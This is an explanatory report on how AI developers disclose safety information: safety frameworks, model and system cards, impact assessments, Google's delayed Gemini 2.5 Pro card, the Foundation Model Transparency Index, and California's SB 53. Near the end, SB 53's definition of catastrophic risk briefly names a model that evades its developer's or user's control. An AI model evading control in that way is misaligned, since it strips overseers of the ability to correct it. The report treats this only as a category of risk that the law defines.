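# What AI Developers Disclose About Themselves: Safety Frameworks, Model Cards and Impact Assessments as a Basis for Outside Scrutiny

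## What companies publish about their AI systems, and how outsiders use it

In AI governance, self-disclosure is information that a company writes and releases about itself or its AI systems, either by choice or because a law requires it. Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, but few people outside the developer see the tests that staff ran before release, the problems they found, or how the company uses a model internally. This internal deployment often begins before the public has heard of the model. Watchdog groups, researchers, journalists and prosecutors who want to question a developer about these things usually have to start from its own documents.

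Three kinds of document matter most. A safety framework is a standing policy that also covers models the company has not built yet. A model card, or its longer successor the system card, accompanies one model. An impact assessment covers a system in a particular setting and is usually written before the system is in use.

### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The core of the framework is a conditional promise, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* as an "if-then" relationship between two measurements: if the indicator of risk reaches a certain level, the protection must reach a corresponding one. In practice, companies mostly state the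 "if" as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, pairs a threshold for cyberattack capability with a recommended level of security. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people who plan major cyberattacks "sufficient uplift" that Google would expect them to do additional harm "at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers could manage without generative AI. The recommended security level, "2+", is meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) from insiders and from well-funded outside groups short of governments. Google reasons that state hackers might want such a model, but that defenders can automate too and stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

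Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google's staff run early warning evaluations, with an alert threshold meant to be triggered before the model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If the alert is triggered, they analyse how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan. Google releases a model that has reached the level to outside customers only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough).

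An outsider could check only some of this. Google gives no numbers for "sufficient" or "severe", and it allows itself to move an alert threshold if the alert goes off while staff think the model is still far from the danger level. OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", more concretely. A model can reach it, for example, by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice of 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached Critical, and that it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Readers could at least compare that decision with the definition, although a word like "many" still leaves the company some discretion.

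Safety frameworks are recent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework.

Publishing safety frameworks had been the habit of a few companies, but it became something like an industry norm in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has the full text. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds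 at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how they had chosen them. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all. They could change their approach, but had to publish the change and their reasons. They could also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

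The definitions near the end of the text include a sentence that is important for outside scrutiny: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The signatories did not specify who should be able to make that assessment, and they agreed no penalties. According to METR's survey, four more signatories joined later, and twelve frameworks had been published by December 2025. A California law, SB 53, now makes such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

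### Model cards and system cards

The model card is older and arose from a different concern. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) observed that people tended to discover a model's systematic errors only after it was in use, often because the errors affected them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions, but machine learning models had no equivalent.

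"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model. It has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Performance may vary with factors such as a person's age or skin type, the camera, or the lighting. The record should show results for each factor and for combinations of factors, because a good average can hide a failure that affects one group.

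"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, one of which is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The developers list its intended uses as light-hearted applications, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and descriptions for blind users. They rule out using it to judge emotion. They tested the program on a public collection of celebrity photographs and give four kinds of error rate by age and gender. The false discovery rate, which is the share of reported smiles that were wrong, is much higher for older men than for other groups. The caveats note that the photographs had no labels for race or skin type, a known source of errors, so the card has no results for either.

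The other card compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and the later one did better. The comparison shows why a card needs updating with every new version of the model.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended third-party audits as well. They also accepted that developers might not be able to describe their training data in full.

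The two-page format became too limited for general-purpose models, which can do tasks as different as writing code and writing poems. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template has a heading for ethics but no dedicated place for safety evaluations. System cards are longer reports that also cover safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release, though the names are not settled and Google still calls its reports model cards. On a typical page, the developer's staff name a risk, describe the tests, give the scores and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It had also noted, in that model's system card and the previous one, that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder, and it conceded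 that the assessments involved were "more subjective than we would like". Much outside scrutiny consists of comparing the commitments in a developer's framework with its own account, in the system card, of whether it kept them.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how its owner will limit the harm. The form comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, United States federal agencies must describe the likely environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), an essay on the limits of transparency, cites Michael Schudson's history of the subject to explain that the assessment was to come before approval so that the public could take part while the plan was still taking shape. From the 1990s, privacy officials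 adapted the form to databases of personal information.

An AI impact assessment is usually a list of questions with the system owner's answers. The questions cover what decision the system will make or help a person make, who is subject to it, and what data about them the system uses. They also cover how badly a mistake would harm those people, whether it could be undone, and who can overrule the system. Canada's federal government requires its departments to answer questions like these before they automate decisions about people.

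An impact assessment often comes from the organisation that uses the system rather than the one that built it, so it can cover matters that model cards do not, such as whether a clerk has time to look again at a rejected claim. But it is largely a forecast, written with little evidence from actual use, and outsiders may have to wait until the system has been running for some time before they can test it.

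### Who gathers the evidence, who sees it, and when

Publishing a document is a different thing from letting somebody check it, and both differ from letting somebody watch.

| | Who gathers the evidence | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company | The public, or whichever authority the law names | At set moments, such as a model's release |
| Audit | An outside examiner, with whatever access the company or the law grants | The examiner; other people often get only a summary | Once, or at intervals |
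| Continuous monitoring | A regulator or its agent | The regulator | Throughout development or use |

Companies choose which evidence to publish, and an auditor can ask for the rest only within the terms of the job. In version 2.2 of its policy, which METR's survey quotes, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its test reports and, roughly once a year, to pay a third party to review whether it had followed its own procedures. The review was to cover procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have found Anthropic fully compliant without judging whether its models were safe.

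Continuous monitoring is familiar from other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In AI, "monitoring" can also mean developers watching their own models. OpenAI used automatic monitors to continuously watch every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, but the alarms went to its own security staff. The public knew of this monitoring only because OpenAI disclosed it in a published notice.

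### From a published claim to a consequence

A published document helps outsiders hold a company to account only if it contains claims definite enough to be wrong. Someone outside the company has to compare those claims with another document, or with what the system or the company visibly does, and ask the company about any discrepancy. Someone must also be able to penalize the company if its answer is bad, whether through a fine, a lost contract or an embarrassing headline.

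Tarn, an invented company, sells a coding assistant. In its safety framework, Tarn promises to test every new model for hacking ability before any customer can use it. It releases a model in June, but the hacking tests in the system card are dated July. A graduate student reads both documents and notices the discrepancy. When a reporter asks Tarn to explain, it replies that the June release was a "preview" and that the promise did not cover previews. The state's attorney general, who can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks (as California's now can), finds no such exception in the framework and opens a case.

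The student's check depended on every part of this. If Tarn had promised only to test "as appropriate", testing in July would have met the commitment as well as testing in May. The student would also have had nothing to compare if Tarn had left the dates out of the card. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "as appropriate" and "may consider" in most of the frameworks they examined, even for decisions as large as pausing development.

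*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that there is no accountability without a critical audience, meaning people with the interest and ability to examine what an organisation releases. An organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant audience cannot understand them. System cards are long and technical, and probably few people read them closely.

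If the student posted her finding on a forum and no reporter picked it up, Tarn would never have to give its reasons, and the excuse about previews, the most revealing thing in the story, would never come out. If the reporter asked but no official had any power over the matter, Tarn could give the same answer, or none, and carry on selling. These cases fit a distinction that Ananny and Crawford borrow from the political scientist Jonathan Fox. Accountability is "soft" where an organisation must answer for its actions, and "hard" where somebody can also punish it or make it pay compensation.

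### Seeing a system and controlling it

Ananny and Crawford doubt that transparency can do what, in their account, people hope it will: give observers insight into a system, and through that insight the knowledge needed to govern it. Observers may not understand what they see. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay. Systems that learn keep changing, so even the complete code and training data would give only a snapshot. An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the part that matters. Finally, exposure gives control only over those it can hurt, and they cite data brokers, who have so far withstood calls for openness. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code, and worrying less about looking inside it.

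Part of this argument does not apply to safety frameworks and system cards. It is aimed mainly at the idea of opening the "black box", and these documents reveal little about how a model works inside. They give the reader a dated statement from a named company. Tarn's student could tell that a July date came after a June one without knowing how a neural network works. A published statement at least establishes what the company can be held to, and it lets outsiders see when the company backs away from it. As Stelling and colleagues argue, once a company has written down how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it later accepts more.

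The reply does not answer the objection about power, however, and its strength depends on how exact the wording is. A small episode at Anthropic shows both points. The first version of its policy required new evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished the latest round three days late, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. Without a stated interval there would have been no missed deadline to report, but Anthropic found the lapse in its own review and decided what should follow. It lengthened the interval to six months. Anyone can compare the two rules because the company keeps old versions of the policy online, but in 2024 nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep the earlier one.

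## Voluntary model reports: Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro card and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anthropic's late evaluations became public because Anthropic reported them. In the spring of 2025, outsiders noticed a lapse at Google without the company's help, because anyone who looked for a safety report on its newest model could see there was none.

### A release without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, without publishing a model card or any other account of its safety tests.

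Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. Google accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies in October 2023 and signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Google could hardly argue that the White House promise excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro after advertising it as the leader, but none of the three texts set a deadline for the report.

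On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that staff had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she said that Google first releases such a model in a limited way, improves it using feedback, and publishes the card at the production launch. She also said the safety tests were already done.

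If so, Google had the results and was holding back only the write-up. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that without a card, nobody outside the company could know whether it had run any safety evaluations. "Limited" was also an odd word for a release to hundreds of millions of people. Google's explanation is close to the one the invented company Tarn gave for its "preview".

### What Google published, and when

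The first card came on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when Google changed the model's label from "Experimental" to "Preview". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes the Experimental and Preview versions as essentially the same. The card was a few pages long, with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager". The main complaint in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) was that Google had left out the results of its safety tests.

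Google said it would publish a more complete report "once per model family". Bankston pointed out that this rule might leave retrained models without published safety results of their own. Developers often retrain a model for a specialized task, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave very differently from the original.

In the opening paragraph of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Google added one on 28 April, a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. It described "significant" improvement in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. By 9 May Google had revised the card again and removed the promise of regular reports from the opening paragraph. The new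 version replaced the old one at the same web address, so outsiders can compare them only because other people saved copies.

Google's full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any capability threshold in Google's safety framework. PauseAI noted that the company had still not named its outside testers or said whether they included any government.

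By the summer, Google's documentation was about average for the industry. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the nonprofit's July comparison of seven companies, rates Google's detail on biological and chemical risks as moderate. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus got a high rating, with at least ten evaluations reported, while DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject. So the strongest complaint against Google is that people used the model for weeks with little or no published information about its safety.

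### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the former Defence Secretary Des Browne. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they demanded that Google define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations of all future releases. They also demanded that it name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say exactly when they did so.

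The signatories defined deployment in direct response to Doshi. If a company decides when a release stops being an experiment, it also decides when its promises begin to apply. Their definition would remove that choice, because anyone can check whether a model is open to the public.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models underwent rigorous safety checks during development, including by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement, as the two magazines quoted it, did not address the definition of deployment.

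Google then disclosed two more facts, but only in response to a TIME reporter's questions. It named three of its outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and it admitted that it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March. The second fact is probably the most important in the affair, because it means the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release. A reader of Google's statement would naturally have assumed that the institute had tested the model beforehand.

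Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The Seoul signatories had agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google maintains that it did assess them, and PauseAI accuses it only of violating the "spirit" of that commitment. PauseAI's stronger charge concerns Google's promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about this, and it gave the explanation five months after the release. The commitment has no deadline, so Google could still say it kept the promise.

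Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had done similar things. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after the launch, and declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report on it by the end of August. The British government had the power to propose a law, and its technology secretary had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share safety tests. By the time of the letter, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, and Google, though called on to answer for its conduct, faced no penalty.

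### How Google has timed and filled its later cards

Google has since published the cards for its leading models on time. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, gives the same date for the card's latest update, so the card was published no later than that day. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives only the date of the latest update, 27 June 2025, and does not show that the first card was three weeks late. The list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a note, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Under the practice that Doshi described, Google does not need to publish a card for a model that remains experimental.

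The documents have also grown. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the company now gives more essential information than before, and mentions training data, distribution and intended uses. A separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), presents findings on severe risks, covering weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A commentary in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter objected that Google had again not named its outside testers. Named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release. Cards for smaller models can still be thin. For example, readers must turn to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash to find the acceptable uses of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

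Gemini 4 raised the question of what counts as a release again, in a milder form. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders first* (Riley, 2026) reported the same day that Google was giving it to cybersecurity defenders first. Everyone else got it on 13 October, which is also the date of the card's latest update. The public therefore had a card from the first day, but the list does not show whether the defenders had one two weeks earlier. Still, a release to defenders fits the ordinary meaning of "limited" much better than what Google did in March 2025.

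Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, runs to more than 90 pages and has a section on independent outside testing for each of three kinds of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It discloses much more than the card of April 2025. The improvement cannot be credited to the parliamentarians alone, since by then California required a report with each new frontier model.

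### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

One company's record is weak evidence about an industry. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card in large part to show limitations and test results. Liang's team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose own cards were sparse or missing, and found that adding a card was moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads.

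The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far fewer developers in far more depth. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started it in 2023 to score the large companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. A company earns a point for each of the 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The researchers give each indicator a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good answer.

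The indicators follow the supply chain. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them are "upstream" and cover the data, data labelers, computing power and energy that go into a model. For instance, a company must name its top five sources for each method it uses to acquire data. Other indicators concern the model itself, including its size, its abilities, its risks and who tested it. "Downstream" indicators cover how the company distributes the model, what it allows users to do, and how the model affects society.

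At first the researchers gathered public information themselves and sent the companies draft scores, which they could dispute. From 2024 the researchers asked each company to write a transparency report covering the index's indicators. They scored the reports and then discussed the results with the companies, which could clarify their answers or disclose more.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest score |
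|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies earn points for information they first disclosed in their reports. When asked for these reports, companies disclosed new information for about 17 indicators on average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the share of approached companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written reports in 2024, did not agree to do so in 2025. For the six companies without a report of their own, the researchers searched public sources with the help of AI agents and checked the agents' findings by hand.

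The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website, so the index has no scores yet for the models of 2026.

### The 2025 scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of just over 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's by 37 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Google's by six.

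The topics on which the companies disclosed least included training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. The companies disclosed more about evaluations, but often too little for an outsider to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen. Although Google publishes model cards, it earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, and neither did OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney or xAI.

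The averages are weaker evidence than they look for Wan and colleagues' conclusion that the progress of 2024 has reversed. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and demanding more for several of the old ones, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. Four newcomers (DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and the two at 14) also pulled the average down. The other nine companies average about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall from 58.

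Better evidence comes from specific facts that a company once published and then stopped publishing. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, yet it still ranked among the top three companies. Stricter questions cannot explain why the figures are missing. Such cases show that some companies began to disclose less, but not how far the industry as a whole did.

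The scores also measure only what a company discloses. A point does not mean that the disclosure is true or the practice good. In 2024 several companies earned points on labour by stating that they used no human workers to create training data. A developer could in principle test its models recklessly, describe the testing in detail, and outscore a more cautious developer that disclosed less. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not show whether its models are safer than Anthropic's or Google's.

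### Why silence should defeat itself

An old argument in economics suggests that developers would disclose this information even without an index, a letter or a law. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, a seller will voluntarily reveal private information because buyers will assume the worst if it stays quiet.

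Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its product's quality and can prove it to buyers at no cost. It can stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the quality to be.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect the average and pay 50. Every firm above 50 would then gain by disclosing, and a firm at 80 would gain 30. Once these firms have disclosed, buyers know that a silent firm lies between 0 and 50, and they pay it 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too, so the price paid to silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every firm has disclosed except the one at 0, which has nothing to gain either way.

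A cost of disclosure stops it partway. Suppose disclosing costs a firm 20, through staff time, legal risk or secrets that rivals could use. A firm at the cut-off quality, *t*, earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent. If it discloses, it earns *t* − 20. If it stays silent, buyers assume it has the average quality of the silent firms, which range from 0 to *t*, and pay *t*/2. Setting *t* − 20 equal to *t*/2 gives *t* = 40.

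| Quality of the firm | Earnings if it discloses | Earnings if it stays silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 20 | Silence |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | Silence |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Disclosure |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | Disclosure |

Firms below 40 disclose nothing, so buyers cannot tell the firm at 10 from the firm at 30. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 or more even the best firm has no reason to disclose.

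Cost probably explains some of what AI developers don't disclose, perhaps including the sources of their training data. In 2025 Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, and a company that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the next plaintiff. Cost is a less convincing reason not to publish a safety report. If Doshi was right that Google had finished its tests before March 2025, writing up the results would have cost very little compared with building the model.

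### Where the argument fails for AI

Grossman and Milgrom assume that firms can prove what they disclose. A buyer can check the label on a sack of flour by weighing it, but a reader of a model card cannot repeat most of the tests it reports. If a low-quality firm can claim to be a high-quality one, buyers have to discount every claim, and firms that really are high-quality gain little by disclosing. Google told reporters in April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but a careless developer could have said the same.

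Buyers must also notice silence and offer the seller less because of it. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the buyers ignore a missing report and still pay a silent firm 50. The other half pay *t*/2 as before, so a silent firm earns 25 + *t*/4 on average. The cut-off is then about 33, and a third of the firms stay silent even though disclosure would cost them nothing. If no buyer draws any conclusion from silence, half the firms stay silent.

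Most users of a free chatbot are probably in the inattentive group. They may also have little reason to care, because the worst risks in a safety report, such as help with a biological weapon, fall mainly on people who never chose the product. The index offers some support for this reading. The four scored companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earned about five times as many upstream points on average as the rest. A bank buying a model can send the seller questions and go elsewhere if the answers are poor. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

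The argument also depends on a scale on which everyone agrees that more is better. Developers run different tests, set their own thresholds and judge their own results, so a reader cannot easily rank two models by their cards. Readers may also disagree about whether a high score is good. A high score on a hacking test suggests a risk of misuse, but it may appeal to a customer who wants help with security. People noticed when Google's card was missing in 2025, but because no list of expected results exists, readers often cannot tell when a company has run a test and left it out of a 90-page report.

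## California's frontier AI law: why lawmakers chose disclosure over continuous monitoring

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. In the act's findings, legislators noted that the major companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Google's late model card and the low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fit that finding.

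However, the state does not monitor developers' work or require anyone to audit what they publish. The legislature passed a much stronger bill in 2024, and its failure to be enacted explains a good deal about the law California later adopted.

### The stronger bill that failed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against cyberattacks and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and the attorney general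 could have asked for unredacted copies of its records.

A new Board of Frontier Models would have set the standards for audits and updated the law's scope. If a model caused deaths or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

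Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whatever people used it for. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology, and he asked three experts to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute.

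### "Trust but verify"

In June 2025 the experts' working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which drew much of its argument from older industries. In the 1950s tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, but publicly stressed that the science was uncertain. They later lobbied successfully to keep the warning on cigarette packets to a single line. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately, but the company described such projections as speculative.

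Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI developers, like those companies, know more about the dangers of their products than anyone else does, and that the public may learn of those dangers too late unless someone makes the developers share what they know. They did not accuse the developers of having the same motives.

They called their approach "trust but verify". The state would trust developers to assess their own models and require them to publish the results. Outside testers with legal protection, whistleblowers and an accident-reporting system would help verify those results. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is "often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms". This is partly because a company can mislead, and partly because developers do not fully understand such a new technology, so even an honest report can miss a risk.

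The working group endorsed no particular bill, but Senator Scott Wiener quickly took up its ideas. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented a greatly expanded SB 53 as building on the group's approach. By 5 September, eight days before the final vote, the bill's backers had narrowed it to answer its opponents.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before it was narrowed | SB 53 as enacted |
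|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Size test for the main duties, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who could update the law's scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |

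Lawmakers mainly cut provisions for verification. Besides the audits, they removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who can include hired testers, and they made developers' assessments of internal risk confidential. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Senate passed the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

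### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law's full text. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

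Those duties concern only catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
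- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harms its users one at a time falls outside this definition, however many it harms.

| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Always in place; reviewed at least once a year |
| Changed framework, with a justification | The public | Within 30 days of a material modification |
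| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | The public | Before release or at the same time |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
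| Warning of an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of internal deployment. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. The committee's staff wrote that the act "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks.

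Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. A system card or model card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have violated this rule, if the model was above the computing threshold. Calling a release "experimental" does not by itself exempt it. The act exempts releases whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model, and Google said it used experimental releases to gather feedback. But it would be hard to argue that this was the primary purpose of releasing a product to hundreds of millions of people.

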